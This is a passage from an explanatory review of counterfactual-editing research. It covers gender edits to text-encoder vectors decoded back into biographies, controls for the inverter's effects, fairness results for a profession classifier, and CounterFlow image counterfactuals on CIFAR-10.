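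Pronouns, titles and first names changed as expected, but other words changed too. When MiMiC moved men's biographies towards women's, "maternal", "newborn", "domestic" and "colleagues" became more common, while "enterprise", "hardware", "founding" and "prof" became less common. When it moved women's biographies towards men's, "developer", "managers" and "adventure" became more common, while "caring", "classrooms", "refugee" and "abuse" became less common.

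Some rewrites changed the person's career. The reconstruction of one biography describes a male doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. After MiMiC, the doctor is a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. MiMiC+ turned another man's medical degree into a nursing qualification. The edits also often replaced "Dr." with "Ms." in male doctors' biographies.

Avitan and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the encoder represents subtle cues correlated with gender. That seems right, but the cues may not be stereotypes that the encoder applies to individuals. The changes from doctor to nurse could reflect the different mix of professions among men and women in Bios, as in the earlier example of surgeons and nurses. Fitting the edit to doctors alone would help separate the two explanations.

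The word lists also contain noise, including fragments such as "kau" and ten-digit numbers. The researchers excluded only words that occurred fewer than five times and didn't test individual words for significance, so a few unusual biographies could put a word near the top.

### How much comes from the inverter?

The inverter changes texts even when the vector is unedited. It paraphrases and sometimes replaces numbers or places. It also makes the text more predictable. The language model Mistral-7B has a perplexity of 22.6 on the original biographies and 18.2 on their reconstructions from unedited vectors. Comparing the text produced from an edited vector with the original would therefore mix the effects of the edit and the inverter.

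Comparing each rewrite with the unedited reconstruction controls for changes that the inverter makes to both. By this standard, the edits hardly affect fluency, with perplexities between 18.3 and 19.1. The word comparison uses the same control, but annotators rated readability by comparing the rewrites with the original texts, so the inverter may be responsible for part of the loss in readability.

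The control assumes that the inverter works as well on edited vectors as on natural ones, but it was trained only on vectors of real texts. If no text has the edited vector, the corrector can't match it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes this problem for vectors with added random noise, and a class edit could cause it too. The inverter might then produce phrases about women that are common in its training data, and the comparison would wrongly attribute them to the edit.

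Re-encoding the rewrite and measuring its distance from the edited vector would show how well the inverter worked. Random edits of the same size, like those Ravfogel and colleagues used, would show which words change after any edit of that size. In the 2026 work on *MUtE*, Saillenfest adds another control by decoding the vectors of true counterfactual texts. Differences between these decoded texts and the decoded edits can't come simply from passing a vector through the inverter.

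None of these controls shows that a model uses the information. An inverter is in effect a very powerful probe. It shows that the encoder's vector contains cues about nursing or hardware, but a classifier built on that vector may not use them.

*VERS* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from an edited description to a change in the representation. One model describes a hidden representation in words, the researchers edit the description, and another model turns the original and edited descriptions into vectors. The method builds a steering direction from these vectors, so the researchers can read the intended change before they apply it.

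### Using the rewrites as training data

Avitan and colleagues also added the rewrites to the training data of a profession classifier built on RoBERTa. The gap is the combined figure from the earlier fairness tests.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 0.143 |
| Unedited reconstructions only | 81.5% | 0.137 |
| Originals without gender words | 85.3% | 0.112 |
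| Originals and LEACE rewrites | 86.6% | 0.130 |
| Originals and MiMiC rewrites | 86.1% | 0.121 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ rewrites | 85.8% | 0.106 |

Adding MiMiC rewrites reduces the gap by 15%, and adding MiMiC+ rewrites reduces it by 26%, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting words such as pronouns, a much simpler method, reduces it by 21%, which is more than MiMiC but less than MiMiC+.

The experiment didn't include a classifier trained on the originals plus their unedited reconstructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from changing the gender. Paraphrases alone might make a classifier less dependent on particular words, and the small drop from 0.143 to 0.137 with reconstructions only is consistent with this.

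### Counterfactual images

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) is the closest parallel to the biography experiment. It edits a vision model's vector and decodes the result into a picture, so anyone can see what the edit changed. The decoder also receives a separate code, computed from the original image, for details that the vector doesn't determine, such as pose and texture. This lets it change the original picture instead of generating a new one. The text inverter has no such code and must reconstruct every detail from the vector, which may be why names and places change unintentionally.

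*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) edits the pixels directly. To learn to turn frogs into ships, for example, it takes a batch of each and pairs every frog with the most similar ship, measuring similarity in the compressed representation of a separate, pretrained network. Several frogs can share a ship, and some ships may have no partner, so the pairing is not a coupling in the optimal transport sense.

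For each pair of images x₀ and x₁, the method picks a random point on the straight line between them, (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. It trains a network to predict the displacement x₁ − x₀, given that point, t and the two class labels. A second training objective rewards images that the classifier under study assigns to the target class. To edit a new image, the method needs no second image. It starts from the new image's pixels and follows the network's predicted direction in 40 small steps.

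Sevellec and colleagues score validity as the percentage of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. They measure realism and closeness with FID, the distance between the image features of two groups. For realism, they compare the edited images with the target class, and for closeness, with the source class. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. C3LT is an older method.

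| Method | Validity | FID to target class | FID to source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFlow | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| CounterFlow with random pairs | 99.9% | 63.3 | 125.1 |
| CounterFlow without the classifier objective | 68.9% | 67.6 | 112.9 |
| C3LT | 99.0% | 115.0 | 153.4 |

Pairing similar images mainly keeps the results closer to the source class. But FID compares groups of images, so it can't show whether each image stayed close to its own original. If we shuffled the edited frogs so that each original was matched with another frog's result, both FIDs would stay the same. The evidence for individual images comes from looking at the published examples, where backgrounds stay largely unchanged and the new object often keeps the old one's colours and orientation.

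The perfect validity score also calls for some caution, because the method trains against the same classifier that later scores it. Without that training objective, nearly a third of the images fail to change class. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, validity falls to 83.5%, which suggests that some successes on the ordinary classifier depend on small changes a person would consider irrelevant.

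In most examples, the classifier's decision flips early on the path, and the remaining steps make the image look more like the target class. The final image therefore contains many changes that weren't needed to flip the decision. Sevellec and colleagues also disabled a preprocessing step of the classifier, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%, and trained CounterFlow against the weakened version. Validity stayed at 100%, and both FIDs changed by less than two points. Images with similar scores can still differ, but these results suggest that the images depend more on how frogs and ships differ in the dataset than on which features a particular classifier uses.
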